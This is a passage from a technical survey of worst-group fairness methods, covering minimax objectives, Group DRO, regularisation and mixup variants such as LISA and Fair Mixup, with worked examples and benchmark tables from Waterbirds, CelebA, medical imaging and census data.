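The worst-subgroup criterion, also called the minimax objective, acts on the highest subgroup loss itself instead of the differences between subgroups:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The minimax model has the smallest possible maximum subgroup loss within the chosen family of models. In the toy example used for FairGrad, group A's loss is $\theta^2$ and group B's is $(\theta-1)^2+1.5$. The minimax model is the best one for B, $\theta=1$, with losses of 1.00 for A and 1.50 for B. Equalising the losses would require $\theta=1.25$, which raises both to 1.56. If B's loss is instead $(\theta-1)^2$, the minimax model has $\theta=0.5$ and a loss of 0.25 for each group, so minimising the maximum also equalises the losses.

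Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give the general argument that a minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model in the same family that equalises errors. Suppose a model has error $e$ in every group. The minimax model has the lowest possible highest group error in the family, so none of its group errors can exceed $e$. If it is strictly better for some group, equalising errors requires making predictions for that group worse than they need to be.

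The argument covers only models from the same family, measured by the same error, and it compares the minimax model only with models that equalise error across groups. Ordinary training may still give the easier group a much lower error. Minimising the worst group's false positive rate can also produce a useless classifier, since one that always predicts "no" has a rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues therefore also study a relaxed problem, which minimises overall error while keeping each group's error, or its false positive rate, below a chosen cap. They solve it with Lagrange multipliers. The relaxed version is useful for ordinary error rates too, because raising the cap slightly can sometimes lower overall error a great deal.

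### The second-worst group

With three or more groups, several models can have the same worst-group error but very different errors on the other groups. Suppose that groups 1 and 2 each make up 10% of the population and group 3 makes up 80%. One model has errors of 30%, 28% and 10%, and another has 30%, 20% and 15%. If no model gets group 1 below 30%, both are minimax models. The first has the lower average error (13.8% against 17.0%), but choosing it leaves group 2 with eight more errors per hundred people than the second would.

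*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different tie-break. Among all minimax models, it keeps those with the lowest second-highest subgroup error, then from these keeps those with the lowest third-highest, and so on. This rule selects the second model.

The rule is fragile when developers have to estimate errors from data. In an example from the paper, one classifier has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups. Another has errors of slightly more than 50% (say 52%), 0% and 50%. A developer can also choose randomly between them for each case. Only the first classifier reaches the minimax error of 50%, so the exact rule selects it. But if the developer overestimates the minimax error by one point, an even mixture of the two classifiers becomes acceptable, with errors of 51%, 25% and 25%. The rule then selects the mixture because its second-highest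 error is much lower, and the third group's error rises from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues respond with a definition of approximate fairness that tolerates such estimation errors, and they prove that it carries over from a sufficiently large sample to the population. For training, they replace limits on the second- or third-highest error with limits on sums of two or three group errors, which are easier to optimise.

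### Group DRO, step by step

The algorithm in *Minimax Group Fairness* trains a model, raises the weights of the groups with high error, and repeats this with a new model trained from scratch each round. It then chooses at random among all the models. With $K$ groups, the proof requires $\ln K/(2\epsilon^2)$ rounds to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value. For two groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 3,466 training runs, too many for a large network.

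Group DRO, in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, changes the weights during a single run. It relies on the fact that the largest subgroup loss equals the largest weighted average of subgroup losses:

$$\max_g L_g(\theta)=\max_{q}\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1$$

The highest average puts all the weight on the worst subgroup. Training could do this at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable. Theirs shifts the weights gradually:

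1. Multiply each subgroup's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$.

Suppose that A's loss is $\theta^2$ and B's is $(\theta-1)^2+0.4$. If A supplies 80% of the data, ordinary training settles at $\theta=0.2$. Group DRO can start from there with equal weights, $\eta=1$ and a step size of 0.25 for the parameter. The losses are 0.04 and 1.04, so the weights are multiplied by 1.04 and 2.83, which gives 0.52 and 1.41, or 0.27 and 0.73 after division. The slope of the weighted loss is $0.27\times0.4-0.73\times1.6\approx-1.06$, and the parameter rises by a quarter of that amount, to 0.47. The first three steps are:

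| Step | A's loss | B's loss | A's new weight | B's new weight | New $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

After the third step, A's loss is 0.54 and B's is 0.47. A is now the worst group, so its weight starts to rise again. Training settles at $\theta=0.70$, with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 and a loss of 0.49 for each group. The highest loss has fallen from 1.04 to 0.49, while the average over the population has risen from 0.24 to 0.49.

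Group DRO's weights, unlike FairGrad's, always stay positive. If B's loss were $(\theta-1)^2+1.5$, A's weight would shrink towards zero and the model would settle at $\theta=1$. Group DRO can therefore give almost no weight to a group whose loss is already low, but raising that group's loss never improves the objective.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the losses are convex, the average of the parameters over $T$ steps approaches the minimax solution at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, but neural networks have no such guarantee. The method adds less than 5% to the running time for a given number of passes through the data.

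### When every training loss is zero

The near-zero training losses that make a constraint ineffective in a large network also disable Group DRO, because every weight is multiplied by about $e^0=1$ and the gradients vanish. The model is already optimal by the minimax objective on the training data, however badly it does on new cases from the worst subgroup. Sagawa and colleagues tested two remedies that stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. One was a much stronger penalty on large parameters, with a coefficient of 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The worst-group accuracies on test data were:

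| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Without stronger regularisation, Group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues' figures show a 17-point gain on Waterbirds, although they describe that result in the same way. The gain may have come from the group weights having some influence before the losses fell to nearly zero.

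Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the worst subgroup. A network that cannot fit every example must make some errors, and ordinary training puts them where they raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network classified 35.7% of the worst subgroup's *training* images correctly under ordinary training, compared with 97.5% under Group DRO. The best form of regularisation depends on the model. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a stronger penalty did not help, but with early stopping Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst subgroup, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

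Small subgroups can still lose more accuracy on new data than large ones. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest subgroup and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each subgroup's loss before comparing them. With $C=2$, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27, whereas a subgroup of 3,500 images would get 0.03, so training gives the small subgroup more weight even when its training loss is no higher. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$ the adjustment was too large, and performance on the larger subgroups began to fall.

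### Noisy weights and noisy labels

Group DRO estimates subgroup losses from small batches, where a rare subgroup may have one example or none. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) found in *STaR-DRO* that this hurt performance when they fine-tuned Llama language models to label the purpose of sentences in messages between patients and clinicians. The training set had only 448 messages, and the groups were nine types of communication, some very rare. Standard Group DRO lowered the F1 score for these types by an average of 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning across the three smallest of the four models.

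They attribute the decline partly to weights that follow chance variation between batches, and partly to the requirement that the weights sum to one, so raising one group's weight lowers the others'. Their variant tracks a running average of each group's loss and raises the weights only of groups that stay difficult, up to a limit. It improved F1 on all four models, though the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only about one point.

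Smoothing cannot solve the problem of wrong labels, which keep a subgroup's loss high as long as the model gives the right answers. If a random fifth of a subgroup's yes-or-no labels are wrong, even a model that gets every true answer right cannot get its average cross-entropy loss below about 0.50. Suppose another subgroup has clean labels and a loss of 0.40, which more training could reduce to 0.30. With $\eta=0.01$, the ratio of the noisy subgroup's weight to the clean one's grows by a factor of about 150 over 5,000 steps. Training then concentrates on the noisy subgroup, where nothing remains to be learned, and neglects the clean one, which could still improve. A large network may eventually reduce the noisy subgroup's loss, but only by memorising the wrong labels.

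Even Waterbirds has this flaw, according to Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, who found three species of landbird labelled as waterbirds. In their results, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% after they corrected the labels. Some of the improvement may come from correct predictions that the wrong test labels had turned into errors, so it does not measure the damage to training alone.

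### Recent results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Papers on new methods usually compare them with ordinary training and Group DRO. Recent examples include *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) in *SAGE*, Jo and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues. The worst-group accuracies below are in per cent, with groups defined by the four combinations of bird and background or of hair colour and gender. The spreads are as published.

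| Source | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6 ± 0.3 | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 47.7 ± 2.1 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 87.2 ± 1.3 | – | – |
| *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 91.4 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 88.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2 ± 4.2 | 89.9 ± 0.6 | 44.6 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 1.3 |

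Group DRO outperforms ordinary training in every row, by 17 to 28 points on Waterbirds and 31 to 44 on CelebA. Most of the variation in the gap comes from ordinary training, whose results differ widely between papers.

The agreement among the Group DRO figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because papers often copy them. The two figures without spreads, 91.4% and 88.9%, are the ones Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) states that it took its Group DRO results for both datasets from the same source and did not retrain the method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran Group DRO on small image datasets, most with 800 training examples. The method raised the average of the subgroup accuracies on most of them, but on one artificial dataset it raised accuracy for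 the minority subgroups and lowered it for the majority.

Liu and colleagues raise a further doubt about Waterbirds. They cut the backgrounds out of the images and trained and tested an ordinary model on the birds alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. Several methods that use the full images, including Group DRO, score higher, so they suspect that researchers have tuned their methods too closely to this benchmark.

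High scores also depend on representative training examples from the worst subgroup. When Liu and colleagues trained Group DRO on a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, it reached only 56.5%, because it had no examples from those subgroups to upweight. Jo and colleagues kept the smallest CelebA subgroup, blond men, but trained only on those without glasses and tested only on those with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8 ± 3.2%, about 30 points lower than on the standard data.

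### A penalty aimed at the worst subgroup's errors

Group DRO works on average losses, while doctors using a classifier see diagnoses that depend on a threshold. At a fixed threshold, a classifier may overdiagnose one group and underdiagnose another even if it ranks patients equally well within both. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, add a penalty for such errors to the ordinary loss. Their subgroups are age bands, sexes and racial groups, all in one list, so a patient belongs to several. For each batch:

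1. Among patients with the disease, the method finds the subgroup with the lowest average predicted probability, which is the most at risk of underdiagnosis.
2. It compares that subgroup's lowest-scoring patients who have the disease with the highest-scoring healthy patients from all subgroups, and adds a penalty if their scores overlap.
3. Among healthy patients, it finds the subgroup with the highest average probability and penalises overlap with the diseased patients in the same way.

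If $s_i$ is a patient's score before conversion to a probability, the overlap in the second step is

$$m=\log\sum_{\text{healthy}}e^{s_i}+\log\sum_{\substack{\text{diseased, in the}\\\text{worst subgroup}}}e^{-s_i}$$

and the penalty is $m$ when positive and zero otherwise. This is a smooth stand-in for the highest healthy score minus the lowest diseased one. With healthy scores of −2 and 0 and diseased scores of 1 and −1, that difference is 1 and $m$ is about 1.25. Because the formula uses every score, more than one patient contributes to the gradient. Lowering the scores of the better-served patients with the disease does not reduce the penalty, so it is less open to levelling down than a penalty on the difference between groups.

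Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 eye scans, to detect glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays, to detect three conditions at once. They compared it with ordinary training and five other methods, using six seeds. Their equalised odds measure is

$$1-\frac12\left(\frac{\min_g\text{TPR}_g}{\max_g\text{TPR}_g}+\frac{\min_g\text{FPR}_g}{\max_g\text{FPR}_g}\right)$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and lower values mean more equal treatment. The results, averaged over age, race and sex, were:

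| Training | Eye scans, gap | Eye scans, AUROC change | X-rays, gap | X-rays, AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| FairBatch (rebalances batches) | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| JTT (upweights misclassified cases) | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversary | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| FaMI (reduces group information) | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
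| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The new penalty had the smallest average gap on both datasets and reduced AUROC the least. Both halves of the penalty contributed, since using only one of them on the eye scans gave gaps of about 0.25. Its lead is less certain on the X-rays, where the reported standard errors are around 0.05 and the next-best gap is only 0.027 larger. The adversary also did slightly better than the penalty for sex on the X-rays.

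A more basic limitation is that the measure compares the worst subgroup with the best, so it would also fall if the classifier did worse on the best subgroup. The study does not report the worst subgroup's own error rates, so the smaller gaps do not show that patients in that subgroup received better diagnoses.

### Adapting tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It makes a prediction for a new row by comparing it with labelled rows from the same table, called the context, without further training. In TabPFN-3, a leading model, each context row receives an attention weight, and the predicted probability of a class is the sum of the weights on rows with that label. This can disadvantage rare subgroups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026)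 reports a simulation in which two small subgroups each supplied 5% of the context. For the median test case from these subgroups, only 23% of the attention went to rows from its own subgroup.

Kim and colleagues correct this by applying Group DRO to a tiny part of the model:

1. They cluster the training rows within each class, using the model's own representations, and treat the clusters as subgroups. The method therefore needs no subgroup labels.
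2. They use 70% of the rows as context and calculate each cluster's loss on the other 30%.
3. They run Group DRO, with the adjustment for subgroup size, on only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. These parameters rescale the vector that determines how a new row distributes its attention.
4. They keep the version with the highest validation accuracy on its worst cluster.

In the simulation, this raised the median share of attention that small-subgroup cases gave to their own subgroup from 23% to 56%. Kim and colleagues then tested the method on Adult and four other tables, which concern bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi trips. They scored it on real subgroups defined by an attribute and the true label, and averaged the results over several attributes:

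| Method | Worst-group accuracy, Adult | Worst-group accuracy, five tables | Mean of subgroup accuracies, five tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, unchanged | 49.2% | 47.9% | 73.8% |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.8% | 48.0% | 73.9% |
| Group DRO on clusters, without a foundation model | 60.2% | 62.9% | 72.7% |
| TabPFN-3 with Group DRO | 67.9% | 72.6% | 79.3% |

The improvement comes from the training objective. When Kim and colleagues adjusted the same 8,320 parameters to minimise average loss, worst-group accuracy was 47.3%, about 25 points lower than with Group DRO. The adaptation took an average of 24 seconds per result, compared with 214 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. It also raised the average across the five tables by 15 to 22 points for four other foundation models.

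The gains may be smaller in use than they look, because of two features of the design. The mean in the last column counts all four combinations of attribute and label equally, so it can rise even if accuracy over the whole population falls. Group DRO also gives more weight to the rarer label, because no cluster mixes the two labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting label imbalance, which does not require finding subgroups.

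The gains were smaller on ACSIncome. Averaged over Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, however, it fell from 77.0% with unchanged TabPFN-3 to 70.9%. The clusters used in training may not match the subgroups used for scoring, so raising accuracy on the worst cluster can lower it on one of those subgroups.

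## Mixup: training on blends of examples from different subgroups

Weights and constraints change how much each training case counts, but they leave the cases themselves alone. After Group DRO has raised the weight of a subgroup with 56 images, the subgroup still has only those 56 images, and a large network can memorise them. Mixup makes new training cases by averaging existing ones. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed it to lower average error, without subgroups in mind. Their rule takes two training examples at random and forms

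$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

where the mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that one person is 30 years old, works 40 hours a week and has a low income (label 0), and another is 50, works 60 hours and has a high income (label 1). With $\lambda=0.7$, the blend is 36 years old, works 46 hours and has the label 0.3. The loss on this blend is lowest when the classifier gives a 30% probability of high income. Training on many such blends therefore encourages the classifier's output to change gradually and evenly between one case and another.

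Training draws $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half. With $\alpha=1$, every value is equally likely. With $\alpha=0.2$, about two thirds of the blends consist of at least 90% of one example, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, mixup becomes ordinary training. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues got better results than ordinary training with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values made the network underfit. On the smaller CIFAR-10 image dataset, they used $\alpha=1$, and the error of one network fell from 5.6% to 4.2%. Mixup adds almost no computation, because a program can blend each batch with a shuffled copy of itself.

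### Why random pairs preserve a spurious correlation

In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of the images show a bird on its usual background. If training pairs images at random, both show a usual background in about 90% of pairs, only one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. Only about 2% of blends include any of the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

Blends of two usual images also preserve the shortcut. Let the background $b$ be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the label $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Usual images have $b=y$. A blend of 70% waterbird on water and 30% landbird on land has $b=y=0.4$, so the background still predicts the label exactly.

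For a given $\lambda$, blending randomly paired images multiplies the covariance between background and label, and the variance of each, by $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$. Blending therefore leaves the correlation between background and label unchanged, even when the rare images are included.

Random pairing also pulls examples towards the dataset mean, which may work against small subgroups. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered examples with random noise added. Averaging over all possible partners of one example $x_i$ shows the alteration, giving $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the dataset. If $\lambda$ is uniform, the example with the larger share of a blend supplies three quarters of it on average, so mixup moves a typical example a quarter of the way towards the mean, which mostly reflects the large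 subgroups.

### LISA: choosing pairs by label and group

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, keep the blending formula but restrict the pairs. Their method, LISA, needs the label and the group of every training example. For each batch, it chooses at random between two rules:

- **Same label, different group.** A waterbird on water gets a waterbird on land as its partner. The blend is still fully a waterbird.
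- **Same group, different label.** A waterbird on water gets a landbird on water as its partner. The background stays the same while the label changes with $\lambda$.

The coding above explains why same-label pairs help. Before blending, the average background is +0.9 for waterbirds and −0.9 for landbirds. A blend of a waterbird on water with weight $\lambda$ and a waterbird on land with weight $1-\lambda$ has the background

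$$\tilde b=\lambda(+1)+(1-\lambda)(-1)=2\lambda-1$$

Because the distribution of $\lambda$ is symmetric around one half, its mean is one half and the mean of $\tilde b$ is zero. For a landbird on land blended with a landbird on water, $\tilde b=1-2\lambda$. This has the same distribution as $2\lambda-1$, since values such as $\lambda=0.7$ and $\lambda=0.3$ are equally likely. The blended background is therefore distributed identically for both kinds of bird, so only the bird, and not the background, can help to predict the label.

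Same-group pairs also break the link between background and label. The average label is halfway between waterbird and landbird for blends over water and for blends over land, so the background doesn't help predict the label. Yao and colleagues found that same-group pairs help more when group and label are strongly linked, and that same-label pairs help more when there are many groups. They used the two kinds of pairs equally often for Waterbirds and CelebA. For CivilComments, where the classifier must sort online comments mentioning any of eight demographic identities into toxic and non-toxic, they used only same-label pairs.

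Zhang, Cisse and colleagues reported that blending only examples with the same label did not produce mixup's gains in average accuracy on ordinary image and speech benchmarks. LISA uses same-label blending for a different purpose, to separate the label from the background.

The rule also contains some hidden reweighting. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, but half of every same-label waterbird blend comes from them, which raises their share of the total to about 12%. A fair test of selective pairing therefore has to compare it with methods that give small subgroups extra weight. Yao and colleagues did this, and their worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

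| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Extra weight for small subgroups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| Plain mixup | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Plain mixup with extra weight | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Mixup within subgroups, with extra weight | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

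Plain mixup did worse than ordinary training on both image datasets, as expected from the correlation argument. LISA improved on ordinary training by 17 to 42 points, but reweighting alone achieves most of that gain. LISA beat the best of the three reweighting methods by only 1.2 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. The choice of pairs therefore seems to explain only a small part of LISA's gain over ordinary training.

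There is better evidence that LISA does what the derivation predicts. On Waterbirds, Yao and colleagues measured how much the classifier's outputs for the same kind of bird differed between backgrounds, using a divergence that is zero when the distributions match. The divergence was 1.89 after ordinary training, 2.91 after plain mixup and 0.13 after LISA. LISA therefore comes close to class-conditional invariance of the output without an adversary.

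Yao and colleagues also prove that LISA has a lower worst-subgroup error than ordinary training and plain mixup in a simple setting. The classifier is linear, the data are Gaussian, the two labels differ in the same way in both groups, and the spurious correlation is strong. The result holds up to a sampling error of the order of

$$\frac{p\log n}{n}+\frac{p}{\alpha n}$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of examples and $\alpha$ here the share of each rare subgroup. The number of examples in a rare subgroup, $\alpha n$, must therefore be much larger than the number of features. Waterbirds, with 56 images in its smallest subgroup and thousands of pixels in each, is far outside that range. When the data contained no spurious correlation, plain mixup did better than LISA in their experiments.

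### Just Mix Once

LISA needs group labels for the training data. *Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022) needs only a yes-or-no mark for whether each training example belongs to the majority or the minority. It blends each majority example with a minority example that has the same class label. If the marks are missing, the method treats the examples that an early version of the classifier gets wrong as the minority. It still needs a small validation set with subgroup labels to choose when to stop training the early version and which final model to keep.

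A variant called GroupJM1 uses full subgroup labels to find the subgroup with the highest loss in each batch. It blends that subgroup's examples with examples of the same class from the other subgroups, then applies Group DRO's weights to the blends. Giannone and colleagues compared both versions with Group DRO and with Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to the examples the early version misclassified instead of blending them. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

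| Method | Subgroup information | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Validation data only | 86.7% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| Just Mix Once | Validation data only | 88.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Just Mix Once | Majority or minority | 90.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| GroupJM1 | Every subgroup | 91.3% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| Group DRO | Every subgroup | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

When the training data have subgroup labels, blending's worst-group accuracy is roughly level with reweighting's on the image datasets and higher than Group DRO's on MultiNLI. Small differences mean little, because Giannone and colleagues report the best of five runs in their detailed comparison with JTT. The gains over JTT also came with losses for other subgroups. On CelebA, accuracy rose by 1.6 points for blond men but fell by 2.4 points for blond women.

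Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also sensitive to how the mixing weight $\lambda$ is chosen. Drawing it uniformly throughout training gave worse results than JTT when only the validation data had subgroup labels, so for the image datasets they used uniform weights for half of training and weights meant to favour the minority example for the other half. In a further comparison, which also seems to give Just Mix Once the true majority and minority labels, it scored 86.1% on Waterbirds instead of 90.5%. JTT fell to 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA in that comparison, probably because it repeated the true minority examples too often, whereas blending had no similar drop.

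Just Mix Once fails if every waterbird in the training data is over water, because there are no waterbirds over land to blend them with. Like Group DRO, it needs at least some examples that contradict the shortcut of classifying birds by their background.

### Subgroup mixup for tables

LISA and Just Mix Once train neural networks on images and text. *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness* (Navarro, Little and colleagues, 2023) adapts mixup to tabular data, aiming for demographic parity. The developer chooses a source subgroup, usually the smallest, and a target subgroup, each defined by the sensitive attribute and the true label.

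1. It picks a random case from the source subgroup.
2. It finds that case's nearest neighbours in the target subgroup.
3. It draws one $\lambda$ and blends the case with each neighbour.
4. It gives each blend the label and the group of whichever parent supplies more of it.
5. It adds the blends to the original data and repeats until there are enough.

Step 4 lets the method work with learning algorithms that cannot accept a label such as 0.3, including many versions of random forests. When the two subgroups have different labels, it also makes the label switch halfway between the parent examples, so the blends encourage a sharp boundary there instead of a gradual transition. Navarro and colleagues recommend pairs with different labels from the same group when that group has too few cases. When the groups' features differ systematically, they recommend pairs with the same label from different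 groups, which encourage the classifier to give the same answer along the line between them.

In one simulation by Navarro and colleagues, one group had ten cases with each label and the other had a hundred with each. Subgroup mixup made a random forest's predictions more equal between the groups without reducing accuracy, and sometimes increased it. Plain mixup made predictions no more equal than training on the original data did. On the records of 20,100 law students, used to predict who passes the bar exam with race as the sensitive attribute, subgroup mixup came closer to parity than the alternatives, including adversarial debiasing, with a small loss of accuracy. Navarro and colleagues measure overall accuracy and the gap between groups in average predictions, so their results don't show whether predictions improved for the worst-served subgroup.

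### Fair Mixup: a penalty along a path

In *Fair Mixup*, Chuang and Mroueh (2021) use blends only to calculate a penalty, so the blends need no labels. The classifier learns its task from the original examples.

Take one random person $x_0$ from group 0 and one person $x_1$ from group 1. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the blend $tx_0+(1-t)x_1$ moves from group 1 to group 0. The classifier's average score along this path is

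$$\mu(t)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(tx_0+(1-t)x_1)\bigr]$$

so $\mu(0)$ is the average score in group 1 and $\mu(1)$ the average in group 0. Fair Mixup penalises the total movement of this average, up or down:

$$R=\int_0^1|\mu'(t)|\,dt$$

The difference between the groups' average scores can never exceed $R$, because upward and downward movements can cancel in the difference but not in the total:

$$|\mu(1)-\mu(0)|=\left|\int_0^1\mu'(t)\,dt\right|\le\int_0^1|\mu'(t)|\,dt=R$$

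For example, the average score might be 0.3 in each group but 0.5 for half-and-half blends. The gap is then zero, but $R=0.2+0.2=0.4$. An ordinary penalty on the gap would be zero for this classifier, whereas Fair Mixup would still flatten the path. Chuang and Mroueh argue that a classifier with a flat path is more likely to treat groups alike on new data. If the score is a linear function of the features, the path is a straight line and $R$ equals the gap, so Fair Mixup can differ from the ordinary penalty only for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

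Each training step needs little extra work:

1. Draw a batch of people from each group and a single value of $t$.
2. Blend them in pairs and calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the input at each blend.
3. Multiply each gradient by the difference $x_0-x_1$, which gives the rate at which that blend's score changes with $t$.
4. Average these rates over the batch, take the absolute value, and add it to the task loss with a fixed weight.

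For equalised odds, both examples in a pair must also have the same true label, and the penalty is the sum of one path term for each label. Another version blends internal representations instead of inputs.

Chuang and Mroueh tested Fair Mixup on Adult, on three CelebA tasks and on 22,835 online comments that mention Black or Asian people. It generally achieved a better trade-off between the gap and average precision than adversarial debiasing or an ordinary penalty on the gap. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The advantage was clear for demographic parity and slight for equalised odds on Adult. Average scores can match while decisions differ, so they also compared decisions at nine thresholds on Adult. In that comparison, Fair Mixup and the ordinary penalty were similar for equalised odds.

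On Adult's training data, the ordering reversed and the ordinary penalty gave the better trade-off. This supports the paper's explanation that the path penalty helps by generalising better to new cases, where constraints and penalties that hold in training can fail. The experiments do not include error rates for individual groups. In the comment dataset, 18.8% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 6.4% of those that mention Asian people, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 12.4 percentage points under exact parity.

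### Many small groups at once

Chuang and Mroueh compared two large groups at a time. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025; first released in December 2024) tested Fair Mixup on up to 81 groups, defined by race, disability, or both. Its 80 tasks used US census data from ten states and four years to predict either whether people have a job or whether their income is above their state's median. The smallest group in each dataset had about 30 people on average.

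Their criterion was multicalibration, which requires a classifier to be calibrated within every group. The violation for a group is the largest mismatch between average prediction and actual outcomes in any band of predicted probability, such as 60% to 70%. Halevy and colleagues scored each method by averaging two percentage changes relative to ordinary training, the rise in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) and the fall in the worst group's violation. Positive scores are better. Some of the results were:

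| Method | Jobs, all groups | Jobs, small racial groups | Jobs, disabled people only | Income, all groups | Income, disabled people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixup | 2.9 | 2.6 | −23.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Balanced batches, no blending | −2.7 | −4.3 | 2.1 | −3.0 | −12.3 |
| Fair Mixup, demographic parity | −3.4 | −5.2 | 3.8 | −3.3 | −10.1 |
| Fair Mixup, equalised odds | −2.3 | −4.1 | 1.7 | −3.6 | −11.1 |
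| Post-processing | 8.3 | 7.9 | −15.3 | 9.9 | −17.8 |
| Plain mixup and post-processing | 10.4 | 9.2 | −29.3 | 11.6 | −11.4 |

Fair Mixup did worse than ordinary training in every case except predicting jobs with disabled people as the only group. Besides blending examples and adding a penalty, the method fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from inside and outside a group, and this balancing seems to cause most of the harm. Balanced batches alone lowered the score by about as much as the whole method did. When a group has few members, Halevy and colleagues' version of balancing also shrinks the sample from everyone else, so the classifier learns less about both.

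Plain mixup did better than ordinary training in most settings, and it added to the benefit of post-processing, which adjusts predictions group by group using a quarter of the training data. Balanced accuracy fell slightly under every method, so the positive scores reflect better calibration. Halevy and colleagues conclude that plain mixup "consistently makes predictors fairer", but their table shows a score of −23.2 in the job task with disabled people as the only group, which implies that the violation rose by about 45%. Ordinary training already gave good calibration for that large group, so a modest absolute change may look large as a percentage.

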